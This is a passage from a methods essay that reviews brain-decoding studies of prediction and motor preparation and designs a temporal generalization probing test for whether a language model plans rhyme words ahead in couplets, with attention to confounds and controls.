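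The overlap near onset need not be pre-activation either. Words in the stories began on average 230 to 240 ms apart, so the word two places back began about 470 ms before the current one. The brain's response 300 ms after the start of that earlier word therefore falls about 170 ms before the current word begins. If the two words had similar embeddings, the model trained at 300 ms would score above zero at that point, just as it would with pre-activation. Removing the preceding words from the embeddings guards against this, but only for linear similarity. Filtering and smoothing may also have spread some of the response to a word to before its onset, although both act over 100 ms or less. In natural speech, the end of one word can also contain acoustic traces of the next.

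The two studies are more compatible than their disagreement suggests. If the early encoding comes from dependencies that survived the correction, the model trained before onset would learn how the brain responds to the words that usually come before a given word, while the model trained after onset would learn how it responds to the word itself. Each model would work at the times it was trained on, but not necessarily at the other's. Azizpour and colleagues found roughly this pattern in their matrix.

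Transfer can also fail for less interesting reasons. Peer reviewers of *Testing sensory evidence against mnemonic templates*, a study of visual search for a remembered pattern, pointed out that MEG mixes signals from many sources, so a stable code in one source might fail to generalize because activity in the others changes. Azizpour and colleagues also note that the code for a heard word keeps changing after onset, so there is no single later code that a prediction would have to match. However, their full matrix includes models trained at many times after onset, and transfer to the time before onset was limited for all of them.

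Another of their analyses avoids the question of codes. They added the next word's embedding to that of the current word and checked whether this improved the prediction of brain activity. Predictions improved only from about 250 ms after the current word began, by which time the next word had usually started. Adding the previous word's embedding helped from the onset of the current word, so the recordings contained traces of words already heard but no detectable trace of the next one. This conflicts with a result from Goldstein and colleagues, who had used the same podcast and found that adding an upcoming word's arbitrary vector to that of the preceding word improved encoding before the upcoming word began.

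### What regressing out later activity can do

Azizpour and colleagues tried once more to separate early encoding from pre-activation. They used regression to remove from the activity before onset everything that the activity after onset could predict. The narrow overlap disappeared, while most of the early encoding remained. They concluded that the activity before and after onset relies on distinct representations.

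The disappearance is less informative than it seems, because the same step can remove genuine pre-activation. Take a single recording site. Let $c$ be the part of its activity after onset that depends on the word, and suppose that a fraction $a$ of this was already present before onset:

$$y_{\text{after}} = c + \varepsilon_{\text{after}}, \qquad y_{\text{before}} = a\,c + \varepsilon_{\text{before}}.$$

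The $\varepsilon$ terms stand for all other activity. Assume that they have the same variance at both times and, because brain activity is autocorrelated, a correlation of $\rho$ with each other. Let $s$ be the share of the variance after onset that depends on the word. Once the regression has removed whatever $y_{\text{after}}$ predicts, the part of $y_{\text{before}}$ that depends on the word is

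$$(1-s)(a-\rho)\,c.$$

An encoding score of 0.15 corresponds to an $s$ of about 0.02, which gives the following results.

| Genuine pre-activation ($a$) | Correlation of other activity ($\rho$) | What remains, as a fraction of $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.3 | −0.29 |

The regression removes the real pre-activation in the second row but leaves nearly all of it in the first, so it does not reliably remove pre-activation. The actual analysis regressed out all the times after onset together, which would usually remove more than regressing out a single time, as in this example.

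Azizpour and colleagues expect the step to remove any genuine pre-activation, so they argue that encoding which survives must come from something else. The third row is a problem for this argument because the activity before onset contained nothing about the word, but the regression added an inverted copy of the later response. A new encoding model could detect this copy, so the correction might have produced some of the surviving encoding. The matrix from before this step is better evidence because it shows that encoding reached back about a second, while the code from the 300 ms peak reached back at most 400 ms.

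### Experiments that control what comes next

Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by choosing the sequence themselves and training the decoder where nothing is predictable. Demarchi, Sanchez and Weisz (2019), in *Automatic and feature-specific prediction-related neural activity in the human auditory system*, played four different tones to 33 people who were watching a film without its soundtrack. The tones came at a rate of three a second, and their order ranged from random to highly regular across blocks. In every block, 10% of the tones were missing.

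They trained classifiers on MEG data from the random block, where no tone gave any clue to the next. Accuracy peaked at about 35% around 100 ms after a tone began, against a chance level of 25%. They then applied the same classifiers to the other blocks. The more regular the sequence, the better the classifiers identified the upcoming tone before it began. This also happened before missing tones, and decoding continued after the moment when the tone should have started. The activity before a tone best matched activity from 125 to 333 ms after a real tone, so it resembled a fairly late stage of processing.

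This is better evidence for pre-activation than the speech recordings provide, because the classifiers could not learn which tone follows which. However, accuracy before the tones was low in absolute terms. All participants also heard the same transitions, so if the lingering response to one tone happened to resemble the response to the tone that usually followed it, the result would look like prediction. Demarchi and colleagues consider adaptation, a weakening of the response to repeated sounds, an unlikely explanation, but they suggest testing it by varying the transitions in future work.

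Kok, Mostert and de Lange found something similar in vision in *Prior expectations induce pre-stimulus sensory templates* (2017). Participants heard a sound that indicated which orientation of a striped pattern to expect. MEG recordings contained a representation of the expected pattern before it appeared, and this representation resembled the response to the pattern itself. *Shared and Diverging Neural Dynamics Underlying False and Veridical Perception* (2025) describes a related effect in people who confidently reported a pattern they had not been shown. A decoder trained on responses to clearly visible patterns in a separate block detected the orientation they reported even before the stimulus.

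Other experiments have not found such early templates. *Prior Expectations of Motion Direction Modulate Early Sensory Processing* used sounds to predict the direction of moving dots, and trained its decoders on separate blocks in which the dots were irrelevant to the task. Across the whole group, the predicted direction could be decoded only from 135 to 180 ms after the dots appeared. *Exploring the role of expectations and stimulus relevance on stimulus-specific neural representations* reports no early template when one letter predicted another, perhaps because 300 ms was too short to form the prediction. In the visual search study, the pattern for the remembered target emerged briefly around the time a stimulus appeared, and was not sustained while people waited. Pre-activation may therefore depend on the task, and it can be brief when it occurs.

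Experiments with speech also need careful control of timing. *Convergent neural signatures of speech prediction error are a biological marker* describes brain responses that seemed to grow stronger before a word's second syllable when the first syllable made it more predictable. But the more predictive first syllables were also longer. When the researchers aligned the recordings to the start of the first syllable instead, the difference disappeared.

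*Prediction Signatures in the Brain* (Maess, Mamashli and colleagues, 2016) compared 69 pairs of German sentences that end with the same noun, such as "He drives the car" and "He gets the car". In 21 listeners, verbs that strongly predicted the noun evoked a larger response than less predictive verbs, and the nouns that followed them evoked a smaller response. Maess and colleagues interpret the extra activity at the verb as pre-activation of the noun. They measured only the amount of activity, not what it represented, so the result cannot show that the brain represented the noun at the verb in the same way as when the noun was heard.

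*Specific lexico-semantic predictions are associated with unique spatial and temporal patterns* (Wang, Kuperberg and Jensen, 2018) comes closer to testing predictions of individual words. Twenty-six people read 240 Chinese sentences, one word per second. The sentences formed pairs that led readers to expect the same final word from different contexts. In one pair, one sentence mentioned someone asleep in a crib and the other a newborn in a hospital, and both pointed to "baby". Wang and colleagues correlated the pattern of activity across the MEG sensors between sentences. Between 880 and 485 ms before the final word, the average correlation was 0.074 for sentences with the same expected word and 0.067 for sentences with different ones. The difference is small, but 18 of the 26 readers showed it.

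Sentences in which listeners expect "baby" also tend to share a topic, which could make brain activity similar without any prediction. Two checks count against this explanation. The difference in similarity did not appear one word earlier, when the topic was often already clear. Wang and colleagues also compared pairs of sentences with the same expected final word but different second-to-last words to pairs with the same second-to-last word but different expected final words. Similarity was again higher when the expected word was the same (0.072 against 0.063), but with so few sentences the difference was not significant ($p = 0.08$).

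They also compared patterns between different times, much as in a temporal generalization matrix. The patterns were similar only at matching times, which suggests that the pattern for a predicted word kept changing. The significant difference also ended about half a second before the word appeared. The study compared two predictions with each other, not a prediction with the response to the word, so it does not test for pre-activation in the strict sense. It gives evidence of early activity specific to a word, but not of a code that persists until the word arrives.

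Azizpour and colleagues describe later work in which Wang's group used brain activity just before a highly predictable noun to infer whether the noun referred to something animate. Readers again had a one-second gap before the noun. Azizpour and colleagues suspect that such a long pause encourages deliberate guessing, which people following a story at normal speed may not have time for.

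## Recordings of people and animals preparing an action

Typists and speakers produce their own words, as language models do, so recordings of their brain activity are a closer comparison for a model writing the rhyming couplet than recordings of listeners. Brain activity is hard to record during speech because facial movements disturb the signal and speakers hear their own voices. Zhang, Lévy and colleagues (2025) therefore studied typing in *From Thought to Action*.

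### Typing a memorized sentence

Thirty-five skilled typists typed Spanish sentences from memory during MEG or EEG recording. On each trial, a sentence of five to eight words appeared one word at a time. After a 1.5-second pause, the participant typed it. During typing, the screen showed only a small square that turned slightly with each keystroke, so the participant had no letters to read.

Zhang and colleagues trained linear decoders for four levels of language: letters, syllables, words and context. They represented context with GPT-2's vector for each word, which also reflects the earlier words of the sentence. The table gives the MEG results; the EEG results were similar but noisier.

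| Level | Average time to type | Decodable for | A decoder trained at onset works for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 103 ms | 1.1 s | 280 ms |
| Syllable | 297 ms | 1.4 s | 320 ms |
| Word | 799 ms | 2.8 s | 360 ms |
| Context | (not applicable) | 3 s | 780 ms |

Before each word, decoding improved first for context, then for the word, then for its first syllable, and finally for its first letter. After the word, it declined in roughly the opposite order, with letters first and context last. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for the old theory that people turn a meaning into words, then syllables, then movements.

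The order of onsets is weaker evidence than it looks. Brain activity related to earlier words could make both GPT-2's vectors and ordinary word embeddings decodable early, as in the studies of listening. Zhang and colleagues tested their decoders on sentences left out of training, but those sentences share regularities with the training sentences. The typists had also just read each sentence, so some of the early activity may be memory of the text rather than preparation to type it.

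The last two columns of the table show that information about a letter lasts about four times as long as any one code for it, and information about a word lasts nearly eight times as long as any one code for the word. The temporal generalization matrices therefore show a band along the diagonal at every level. Brain activity carries information about a word well before the typist starts typing it, but the code has changed by the time the fingers move.

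### Testing a decoder on the next letter

If each letter remains decodable for over a second, several letters must be represented at once. Zhang and colleagues first checked this by training separate decoders for the letters before and after the current one. From a single moment of MEG data, these decoders could identify up to five successive letters. But some of this success could come from dependencies between letters in the stimuli. In Spanish, for example, U almost always follows Q, so a decoder could identify the U from the brain's representation of Q alone.

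Shifted temporal generalization is a stricter test because it never trains a decoder on the next letter. It works like this:

1. Line up the recordings on each key press and call the letter pressed $y_i$.
2. At each time $t$ relative to the press, train a decoder $D_t$ to identify $y_i$.
3. Apply the decoder, unchanged, to held-out recordings at every time $t'$.
4. Score its answers against the next letter, $y_{i+1}$, instead of the current one.
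5. Repeat for the previous letter and for letters further away, making a separate matrix for each shift.

With a shift of $k$ letters, each cell of the matrix is

$$S_k(t,t') = \mathrm{score}\big(D_t(x_i(t')),\; y_{i+k}\big),$$

and $k=0$ gives the ordinary matrix. A decoder that has merely picked up a Q will answer "Q", which is wrong when the next letter is U. To score well, it has to find the next letter in a code that it learned from current letters.

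Suppose someone is typing *datos*, Spanish for "data", at one key every 150 ms. At the moment they press A, decoders trained at three different times should find the following:

| Decoder trained | If the code changes with time | If the code is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 150 ms before a key press | T | D, A and T mixed together |
| At a key press | A | D, A and T mixed together |
| 150 ms after a key press | D | D, A and T mixed together |

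Zhang and colleagues found the changing pattern. The matrices for successive letters contained parallel diagonal bands, each displaced from the last. Every letter seems to pass through the same series of codes, with neighbouring letters at different points at any given moment. A decoder for the current letter can therefore be used to identify the next one, but mainly at a later moment.

The parallel bands add less to the ordinary matrix than they might seem to. If the next key press comes $\Delta$ later, a recording made $t'$ after one press was made $t'-\Delta$ after the next. It follows that

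$$S_1(t,t') \approx S_0(t,\,t'-\Delta).$$

The matrix for the next letter is therefore a shifted copy of the ordinary one, blurred by variation in typing speed. The scheme fully separates successive items only if the band is narrower than the gap between them. The band is narrow enough for words, since a word decoder works for 360 ms and a word takes 799 ms to type. Letters are only partly separated. A whole syllable takes 297 ms to type, so successive keys are usually less than 280 ms apart, and a letter decoder starts to detect one letter before it stops detecting the previous one.

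### From typing to attempted speech

MEG combines signals from many brain areas, so a changing pattern could simply mean that activity moves from one area to another. *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches* (Gadonneix, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings from much smaller areas in two people whom amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) had left unable to speak intelligibly. Surgeons had implanted eight electrode arrays in their brains, each array 3.2 mm across with 64 electrodes. The participants attempted to say about 20,400 sentences shown on a screen.

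All eight arrays produced diagonal matrices, so movement between distant areas is unlikely to explain the pattern. A decoder trained on activity one second before the start of a speech unit could not identify the unit one second after its start, although other decoders still could. Gadonneix and colleagues conclude that successive sounds and words do not interfere with one another because each is at a different stage of the same trajectory.

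Their own figures suggest a good deal of overlap, though, because the codes change too slowly to keep neighbouring items fully separate. A phoneme, or speech sound, lasted 326 ms on average, but a phoneme decoder worked for about 1.03 seconds, long enough for three phonemes. A word lasted 618 ms, and a word decoder worked for 2.45 seconds.

Both papers compare this arrangement to how transformers mark each token's position. The analogy is loose, because a transformer's signal depends on a token's place in the text, whereas the brain code depends on how long it is until the person produces the item. If a language model had a code like the brain's, its representation of "rabbit" would be different at the line break, six words ahead, than at "starving".

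### Preparing to reach without moving

Experiments on monkeys suggest why the brain might encode a plan differently from the action. In a delayed-reach task, a monkey sees a target but must wait for a signal before reaching. Neurons in the motor cortex, which helps control the muscles, are already active during the wait, and their activity depends on the target. Researchers long assumed that this was the same pattern of activity as during movement, but too weak to move the arm.

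*Cortical activity in the null space* (Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues, 2014) proposed another explanation. If a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' firing rates, and one neuron speeds up by five spikes a second while the other slows down by five, the sum stays the same and the muscle does nothing. Kaufman and colleagues found that changes in activity during preparation largely cancel out in this way. They called such patterns output-null, and patterns that do affect the muscles output-potent. A representation of "rabbit" along directions that don't affect the unembedding's output would be output-null in much the same sense.

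Output-null activity could still share many dimensions with movement activity, since only some of those dimensions drive the muscles. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, tested for a more complete separation. They recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in another during reaches to eight targets. For each period, they used principal component analysis to find the ten directions in which activity varied most across targets and time. They then computed an alignment index,

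$$A = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(D_{\text{move}}^{\top}\, C_{\text{prep}}\, D_{\text{move}}\big)}{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sigma_i(C_{\text{prep}})}.$$

Here $C_{\text{prep}}$ is the covariance of activity during preparation, $D_{\text{move}}$ contains the ten movement directions, and $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $C_{\text{prep}}$ in descending order. The numerator is the preparatory variance that the movement directions capture, and the denominator is the most that any ten directions could capture. The index is 1 if the two sets of directions coincide and 0 if they are orthogonal.

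It was close to 0 in both monkeys, and lower than for directions drawn at random from the space that the activity occupied. Most neurons were active in both periods, so separate groups of neurons could not explain this. Instead, the correlations between neurons changed from one period to the other. Across pairs of neurons, the correlation during preparation explained only 11% of the variation in the correlation during movement in one monkey, and 9% in the other.

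### A real plan that fails the transfer test

Activity in the two periods was nevertheless closely linked. Elsayed and colleagues reduced the preparatory activity to two dimensions and the movement activity to four, all at right angles to one another. A linear map from the preparatory dimensions to the movement dimensions predicted the movement activity with an $R^2$ of 0.95 in one monkey and 0.97 in the other. The map also predicted activity well for reaches left out of the fitting.

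To see what this does to a temporal generalization test, let $p$ be a short list of numbers that specifies the planned reach. Suppose that activity is $Ap$ during preparation and $Bp$ during movement, and that every column of $A$ is orthogonal to every column of $B$. A decoder trained during preparation has weights of the form $w = Au$. During movement, its output is

$$w\cdot(Bp) = u^{\top}A^{\top}B\,p = 0,$$

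whatever the plan was. The decoder scores at chance, as it did after the 90° turn in the earlier example, even though $p$ determines the whole movement. A failed transfer test therefore shows that the code has changed. It doesn't show that there was no plan, or that the plan had no effect. Elsayed and colleagues themselves warn against using a decoder from one period to interpret another when the activity has this structure.

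A good linear map doesn't prove that preparation causes the movement either, since two unrelated representations of the same target could also predict each other. Disrupting the preparatory activity gives stronger evidence. Monkeys normally react faster when they have had time to prepare, and Lara, Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex*, cite an earlier experiment in which disrupting the activity during the delay removed this advantage. In their own recordings, the preparatory pattern appeared even when monkeys had to intercept a moving target at once, so it is not just a product of enforced waiting. In that task, it came only a few tens of milliseconds before the movement pattern.

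Separate dimensions might also let an animal prepare one movement while making another, much as a poet might keep a rhyme in mind while writing the words before it. *Simultaneous motor preparation and execution in a last-moment reach correction task* reports that preparation and execution overlap in motor cortex when a reach has to change direction at the last moment.

### Where preparation and action share a code

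Later work has confirmed the separation in some recordings and found much more overlap in others. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* describes the same near-orthogonal arrangement in data from two monkeys. But in *Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands*, the first four movement dimensions captured only 46% of the variance in planning activity in one monkey's motor and premotor cortex, compared with 86% of the variance in movement activity. In a parietal area involved in reaching, the corresponding figures were 87% and 91%. Elsayed's index divides by the most variance that any set of directions could capture, so a similar index for planning activity in these data would be at least 0.46 in the motor areas and 0.87 in the parietal area. A decoder trained on planning activity could therefore transfer well to movement activity in one area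 and poorly in another, even in the same animal doing the same task.

The theory behind the separation is also in dispute. Lebedev (2017), in a commentary on Kaufman's paper, argues that the null-space account conflicts with some earlier findings. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, studied an area that controls smooth eye movements and found that its activity reorganized only partially between preparation and movement. Preparatory activity predicted the coming movement, which they count as evidence against the null-space account. They suggest that the area's output adjusts how strongly the eyes respond to visual motion, so this output can rise in advance without moving the eyes.

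The change can be gradual. *Striatal ensembles specify and control granular forelimb actions* used decoders of activity in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps control actions. It compared decoders trained at different times before a forelimb action with one trained at the moment of greatest force. The early decoders relied on different dimensions of the activity, but the match improved as the action approached. A test with only one early and one late moment would not show this convergence.

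*Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words* (Abramovich Krasa, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) provides the main qualification for speech. Its two participants were in the same clinical trial as those in Gadonneix's study. Each participant heard a nonsense word with three consonants, waited, and then tried to say it. The words covered all combinations of a few consonants, so dependencies in the stimuli could not produce the results.

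In some areas, activity before the attempt already encoded all three consonants. The second and third positions shared part of their code, since a decoder trained on the third consonant could also distinguish words that differed only in the second, with an AUC of 0.73 in the most informative area. In the same area, the patterns for a given consonant had a cosine similarity of 0.58 between the second and third positions, but only 0.30 between the first and second. Abramovich Krasa and colleagues suggest that the first consonant has a more separate code because it is about to drive the movement.

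Decoders also transferred from one stage of the task to another. Decoders trained on recordings of participants listening to the word had AUCs of 0.59 to 0.74 during preparation and 0.68 to 0.74 during attempted speech, depending on the area. This transfer rules out strictly orthogonal codes in these recordings, but the code may still have partly changed between stages. Participants were listening in order to repeat the word, so they may have begun preparing as they heard it.

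Results from other brain areas show less sharing. Khanna, Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans*, recorded 272 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of five people during surgery. The activity before a word predicted its phonemes with an AUC of 0.75. Mostly different neurons responded to phonemes during listening, and the activity of those neurons contained no detectable information about the words people were planning to say. Duraivel, Rahimpour and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neural processes link speech planning and execution*, also report a change between planning and speaking. Prefrontal sites represented separate speech units during planning, while motor regions produced continuous sequences that also reflected transitions between sounds.

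Abramovich Krasa and colleagues also tested how far ahead speakers prepare, using every ordering and repetition of "clouds", "vanish" and "abruptly". In one participant, the first word was decodable before speech began, with an AUC of 0.75 in the most informative area, but the second and third were not reliably above chance (0.55 and 0.48). Both became decodable during speech. Gadonneix and colleagues had found traces of several successive words at once, but they used natural sentences, so some of that overlap may reflect dependencies between the words. They acknowledge one such bias, which is that more than 18% of one participant's sentences began with "I".

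## Designing the test for a transformer

A researcher can read every number in a language model's residual stream exactly and rerun the same text as often as necessary, which no brain recording allows. But a transformer has layers as well as positions, it can attend to its earlier states, and it generates the words that the decoders have to predict. A temporal generalization test for couplets has to account for these differences.

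### From couplets to a matrix

The protocol below uses "rabbit" and "habit" because either can complete the couplet about the carrot. A full experiment would need many such pairs, mostly from larger rhyme families such as "night" and "light".

1. Choose pairs of words that rhyme with each other and that the model's tokenizer keeps whole.
2. Write many first lines that call for the rhyme, and let the model write the second lines. Keep the couplets that end on one of the two words.
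3. Record the stream after every layer, at each position from the last word of the first line to the position where the model reads the rhyme word back in.
4. Assign each first line to training or testing, together with everything the model wrote from it.
5. At each position and layer, fit a linear decoder that separates the two endings. Penalize large weights, because the stream has thousands of numbers and there may be only hundreds of couplets.
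6. Apply every decoder, unchanged, to the test couplets at every position and layer, and compute the AUC.

Each score then has four indices, the position and layer of training and the position and layer of testing:

$$S(p,\ell;\;p',\ell') = \mathrm{AUC}\Big(w_{p,\ell}\cdot h_{p'}^{(\ell')}\Big),$$

where $w_{p,\ell}$ is the list of weights learned at position $p$ and layer $\ell$. For positions 0 to 7 in a model with 32 layers, there are 256 decoders and 65,536 scores. A sensible start is one matrix of positions for each layer, with training and testing in the same layer. Layer-by-layer grids can follow for a few pairs of positions, such as the line break and the emission step.

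The researcher should choose the important cells in advance or on separate couplets. With 200 test couplets, half for each ending, the highest of 65,536 independent scores would reach about 0.68 by chance. Neighbouring scores are correlated, so the real maximum is lower, but picking the best cell and testing it on the same data will still produce false discoveries.

The AUC matters even more here than in brain recordings, because the typical contents of the stream change as the text grows. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained a small transformer on step-by-step Sudoku solutions. They trained probes at the end of the clues to detect whether a particular digit was already present in a particular row, column or box. When they applied these probes later in the solution, accuracy fell towards zero, but the AUC stayed at 1.0 in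 the middle layers. As the grid fills, nearly every digit is present nearly everywhere, so a cut-off learned on a sparse grid no longer fits. Kniazev and Fijalkow conclude that the representation is stable. But the AUC can also be 1.0 after a substantial rotation, as in the worked example with easily separated conditions, so it would help to compare the directions of probes retrained at later positions.

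Second lines also differ in length. The emission step is position 4 in "He ate like a rabbit" but position 6 in the original couplet. If a researcher lines up all couplets by the line break, column 4 mixes emission steps with ordinary ones, and a code that exists only at the emission step will seem to exist earlier. Lining them up by the emission step instead mixes line breaks with other steps. The cleanest solution is a separate matrix for each line length, the approach Giulianelli and colleagues took with their sentences. If there are too few couplets for this, the researcher can make two matrices, one that counts forward from the line break and one that counts backward from the emission step, and look for persistence in both.

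Differences between tokenizers can make token positions hard to compare across models. Ma and Rui note that the Qwen3 and Llama-3 tokenizers encode a comma and the line break after it as one token, while Gemma-3's encodes them as two. Position −1, the token just before the one containing the line break, is therefore the rhyme word in Qwen3 and Llama-3 but the comma in Gemma-3. Comparisons between models should match tokens by their role in the couplet, not by position number.

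### Output code and input code

The test needs two decoders for the later word, an output decoder trained at position 6 and an input decoder trained at position 7.

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, give a reason to expect different codes. They studied GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to about a billion parameters. At each layer, they fitted one linear map from the stream to the embedding of the token just read and another to the final state that determines the next token, then measured how much each map rotated the stream. The first layer turned the stream sharply away from the current token and towards the next one. If larger models behave similarly, the input code for "rabbit" at position 7 will be clearest in the lowest layers, and the researcher should train the input decoder there as well as in the middle layers.

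The researcher applies both decoders to positions 0 to 5. If the output decoder works at the line break, the model represents "rabbit" there much as it does just before writing the word. If only the input decoder works, the early representation looks more like that of a word the model has read. The second case is closer to what brain researchers call pre-activation in listeners.

Both decoders are more convincing if the researcher trains them on ordinary prose. The output decoder can learn from sentences where "rabbit" or "habit" comes next without any rhyme, and the input decoder from sentences where one of the words has just appeared. Neither can then learn that "grab it" goes with "rabbit", just as decoders trained on random tones could not learn which tone follows which. The researcher can also check the output decoder's sensitivity by testing it at the emission step of the couplets,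 where the word is certainly about to appear. If it fails there, its failure at the line break is uninformative.

The test should also run in the other direction, with decoders trained at the line break and tested at positions 6 and 7. The two directions can give very different scores because a decoder trained at the line break relies only on what separates the endings there, while one trained at the emission step may rely mostly on information that appears just before the token is produced.

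### The label problem

The decoders learn from labels taken from the model's own writing. Under greedy decoding, the model always takes its most likely token, so the first line determines the label and a strong decoder could derive it from that line.

In principle, the rhyme word could be recovered from the line-break state of even an untrained network that had read the same first line. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, different prompts leave a standard transformer in different states at the last token, both with random initial weights and after any finite amount of training. The researchers also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same state. Recovering the word would be hard in practice, because their algorithm for reconstructing prompts uses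 the states at every position. They leave efficient recovery from only the last state to future work.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information. The test is therefore whether a simple decoder can extract "rabbit" from the representation at the line break, and whether the same decoder works elsewhere.

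Sampling avoids the fixed link between the first line and the ending, but it has a drawback of its own. Suppose the model writes 50 second lines from the same first line, and 40 of them end in "rabbit". At the line break, all 50 runs have identical activations. No decoder can tell which will end in "rabbit", so the state can contain at most a distribution over endings. This lowers the best possible score. If half of the first lines lead to "rabbit" 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, a decoder that knew these probabilities perfectly would have an AUC of

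$$0.8\times 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.8\times 0.2 + 0.2\times 0.8) = 0.80.$$

The first term covers the cases in which the "rabbit" couplet comes from the first group and the "habit" couplet from the second. The bracket covers ties, which count half. A decoder could still score close to 1 at the emission step. The difference between that score and the one at the line break would come entirely from the words the model sampled in between, and someone who overlooked this could mistake it for a weaker or changed code at the line break.

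The share of sampled continuations that end in "rabbit" is a better label for the line break than the greedy continuation, because the greedy label can be the same for a first line that barely favours "rabbit" and one that almost always leads to it. The researcher can then correlate this share with the decoder's output. Maar and colleagues sampled 50 continuations per prompt for their rhyming tests, which would give a reasonable estimate of the share.

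Once the sampled texts diverge, the activations can contain more information about the ending, but so can the text. Anyone who reads "His hunger was like a starving" will expect an animal. To keep the text from differing, the researcher can supply the second line instead of letting the model write it. If couplets with different first lines all continue with the same six words, any difference in the activations at positions 1 to 6 must come from the first lines. But the model may abandon a plan that doesn't fit the supplied words.

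### A shared cue that looks like a plan

Most couplets in a large collection differ in their rhyme sound, and this difference can let a decoder transfer successfully even when the model hasn't planned a word. Suppose a decoder has to separate couplets that end in "rabbit" from couplets that end in "night", and the stream has two relevant axes, each with noise of standard deviation 1.

- The emission axis is active only at the emission step, with a mean of +2 for "rabbit" and −2 for "night".
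- The cue axis reflects the sound at the end of the first line ("grab it" or "fright"). It is active at every position from the line break on, with means of +1 and −1.

Nothing at the earlier positions concerns the word that the model will write. At the emission step, the best linear decoder weights each axis by the difference between the means, so its weights are proportional to $(2, 1)$. At an earlier position, the mean activity is $(0, 1)$ or $(0, -1)$, and the decoder's average output, in units of its noise, is

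$$\frac{(2,1)\cdot(0,\pm 1)}{\sqrt{2^2+1^2}} = \pm\frac{1}{\sqrt{5}} \approx \pm 0.45.$$

The AUC is therefore $\Phi(\sqrt{2}\times 0.45) = 0.74$ at every position from 0 to 5. With a few hundred couplets, this is far above chance, and a researcher could easily conclude that the model maintains a representation of "rabbit" throughout the line.

The solution is to compare words within one rhyme family. "Rabbit" and "habit" can both follow the cue "grab it", so the cue axis no longer distinguishes them.

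| Comparison | Decoder trained at | AUC at an earlier position | AUC at the emission step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rabbit" and "night" | emission step | 0.74 | above 0.99 |
| "rabbit" and "night" | earlier position | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| "rabbit" and "habit" | emission step | 0.50 | above 0.99 |
| "rabbit" and "habit" | earlier position | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The mistake is easier to make in the reverse direction. A decoder trained at an earlier position learns only the cue axis and scores 0.92 wherever the researcher tests it. That score does indicate a stable code, but the code represents the sound of the first line rather than the future token.

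Comparing within a family does not remove cues from meaning. "Carrot" favours "rabbit" over "habit", and if the stream has an axis for "carrot" at every position, the same calculation applies. The first lines should therefore cover the same topics for both endings. Where possible, the "rabbit" and "habit" couplets should be minimal pairs whose first lines differ in a single word.

A score of 0.50 within families could also mean that the model plans a rhyme sound and chooses the word later. Decoding from ordinary couplets cannot test this, because the planned sound is the same as the sound of the cue. A crossed design can test it by showing the model two lines, one ending in "grab it" and the other in "fright", and asking for a third line that rhymes with either the first or the second.

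| Order of the two lines | Instruction | Sound required |
|---|---|---|
| "grab it", "fright" | rhyme with the first | as in "rabbit" |
| "grab it", "fright" | rhyme with the second | as in "night" |
| "fright", "grab it" | rhyme with the first | as in "night" |
| "fright", "grab it" | rhyme with the second | as in "rabbit" |

Both sounds are now in the text on every trial. Write $o=\pm1$ for the order and $i=\pm1$ for the instruction, so that the required sound depends on the product $oi$. If the stream contains the order along an axis $u$ and the instruction along an axis $v$, but the model has not combined them, a linear decoder outputs on average

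$$o\,(w\cdot u) + i\,(w\cdot v).$$

For either required sound, $o$ and $i$ are both reversed in half of the trials. The scores are therefore symmetric around zero for both sounds, and the AUC is 0.50 whatever weights the decoder has. Percent correct could still reach 75% with a well-placed cut-off, which is another reason to avoid it. A higher AUC at the line break would mean that the model has already computed which sound is required. The same design reduces the label problem, because the linear decoder cannot combine the two facts itself.

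### Controls

Several controls estimate how high a score could be without a plan. Each replaces one ingredient of the experiment and leaves the rest alone.

| Control | What the researcher does | Meaning of a score as high as the real one |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Swaps endings at random between first lines and refits everything | The score is luck, or comes from searching many cells |
| Control task | Gives each cue word an arbitrary label | The decoder has memorized a list of cue words |
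| Static embeddings | Replaces activations with fixed vectors for the words so far | The text alone gives the ending away |
| Random weights | Runs the same text through an untrained copy of the network | Any mixture of the words is enough |
| Position before the cue | Decodes before the model has read the rhyme word | The topic gives the ending away |

Control tasks come from Hewitt and Liang, who gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, such as noun or verb, and trained probes to predict it. A probe can only solve this task by memorizing the assignments. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On representations from ELMo, an older recurrent language model, a linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones. A probe with one hidden layer had nearly the same accuracy on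 the real task (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the random one, so its high accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence that the representation encodes parts of speech. Stronger penalties on the probe's weights improved selectivity when set well, but dropout, a popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably improve it.

For couplets, the researcher can assign an arbitrary label to each cue, such as "grab it" or "fright", and compute the full temporal generalization matrix using these labels. Off-diagonal scores above chance would then show that the cue's identity is encoded similarly at different positions. Transfer by a decoder trained to predict the future word counts as evidence about that word only if its scores are higher than these.

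*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that such control tasks barely resemble language. A word like "love" gets the same label in every sentence, so the best strategy is memorization. The paper instead proposes a control function, which keeps the real labels but makes the representation less informative. The static embeddings in the table follow this approach and serve the same purpose as the passive control systems in the speech studies. They have to include the whole text so far, because the current token at the line break has the same embedding in every couplet and would score 0.50 on its own, however predictive the first line was.

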